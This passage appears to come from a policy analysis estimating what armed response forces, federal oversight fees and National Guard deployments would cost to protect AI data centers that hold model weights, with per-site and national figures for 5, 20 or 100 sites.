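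These loss figures are invented, and nobody knows the chance of a raid well enough to settle the matter. The gap is still a good reason to require a force at the most dangerous sites. It is a weaker reason for a subsidy, because a company that can spend $2 billion on a building can usually afford the guards and pass the cost on to its customers.

Armed guards may also not be the best use of the next $11 million. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project suggest that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Vetting staff and searching bags would do more than armed guards to prevent insider breaches and would probably cost less.

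### Five, 20 or 100 sites

The national total depends mostly on how many sites qualify. The last column of this table includes the alarm operators, patrols and searchers that a nuclear plant needs.

| Sites | Responders | Response force, per year | Nuclear-style guarding, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 265 | $55 million | $85 million |
| 20 | 1,060 | $220 million | $340 million |
| 100 | 5,300 | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

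Federal oversight would add to these totals, though its cost per site would fall as the program grew. Suppose the certifying agency needs 20 people to run the program and two more for each site, at $250,000 per person. The fee would be $1.5 million per site with five sites and $550,000 per site with 100.

From 2027 through 2030, response forces at five sites would cost about 11 percent of the $2 billion in extra security spending that the American Security Project recommends. Forces at 20 sites would cost about 44 percent, and forces at 100 sites would cost $4.4 billion. The comparison is rough, because the organization's paper doesn't specify how much of the $2 billion is for guards, and its only source for the figure is a commercial guide to data center prices. The paper also calls for at least $500 billion of further investment in computing, so the extra security spending would be less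 than half a cent for every dollar of that investment.

Hiring enough responders for 100 sites would be difficult. The 5,300 responders would be more than twice the number of contract guards GAO counted at six Energy Department sites, and nearly six times the number of Federal Protective Service officers. Companies would compete for the same former soldiers and police officers, which would probably push wages above the assumed level. Some recruits would leave police departments that the sites rely on for backup.

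Using the National Guard at 100 sites would take about as many people as the roughly 5,400 service members mobilized for all the city deployments and standby forces at the end of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that continuing those deployments would cost $93 million a month.

Companies can reduce the total by keeping weights in fewer places. A developer with usable copies at five separate sites would pay about $55 million a year to guard them all to this standard. Deleting four of the copies would save $44 million of that. Companies with neighboring buildings could also share one response force, as long as it could reach each building in time and they agreed on which one it would defend first.
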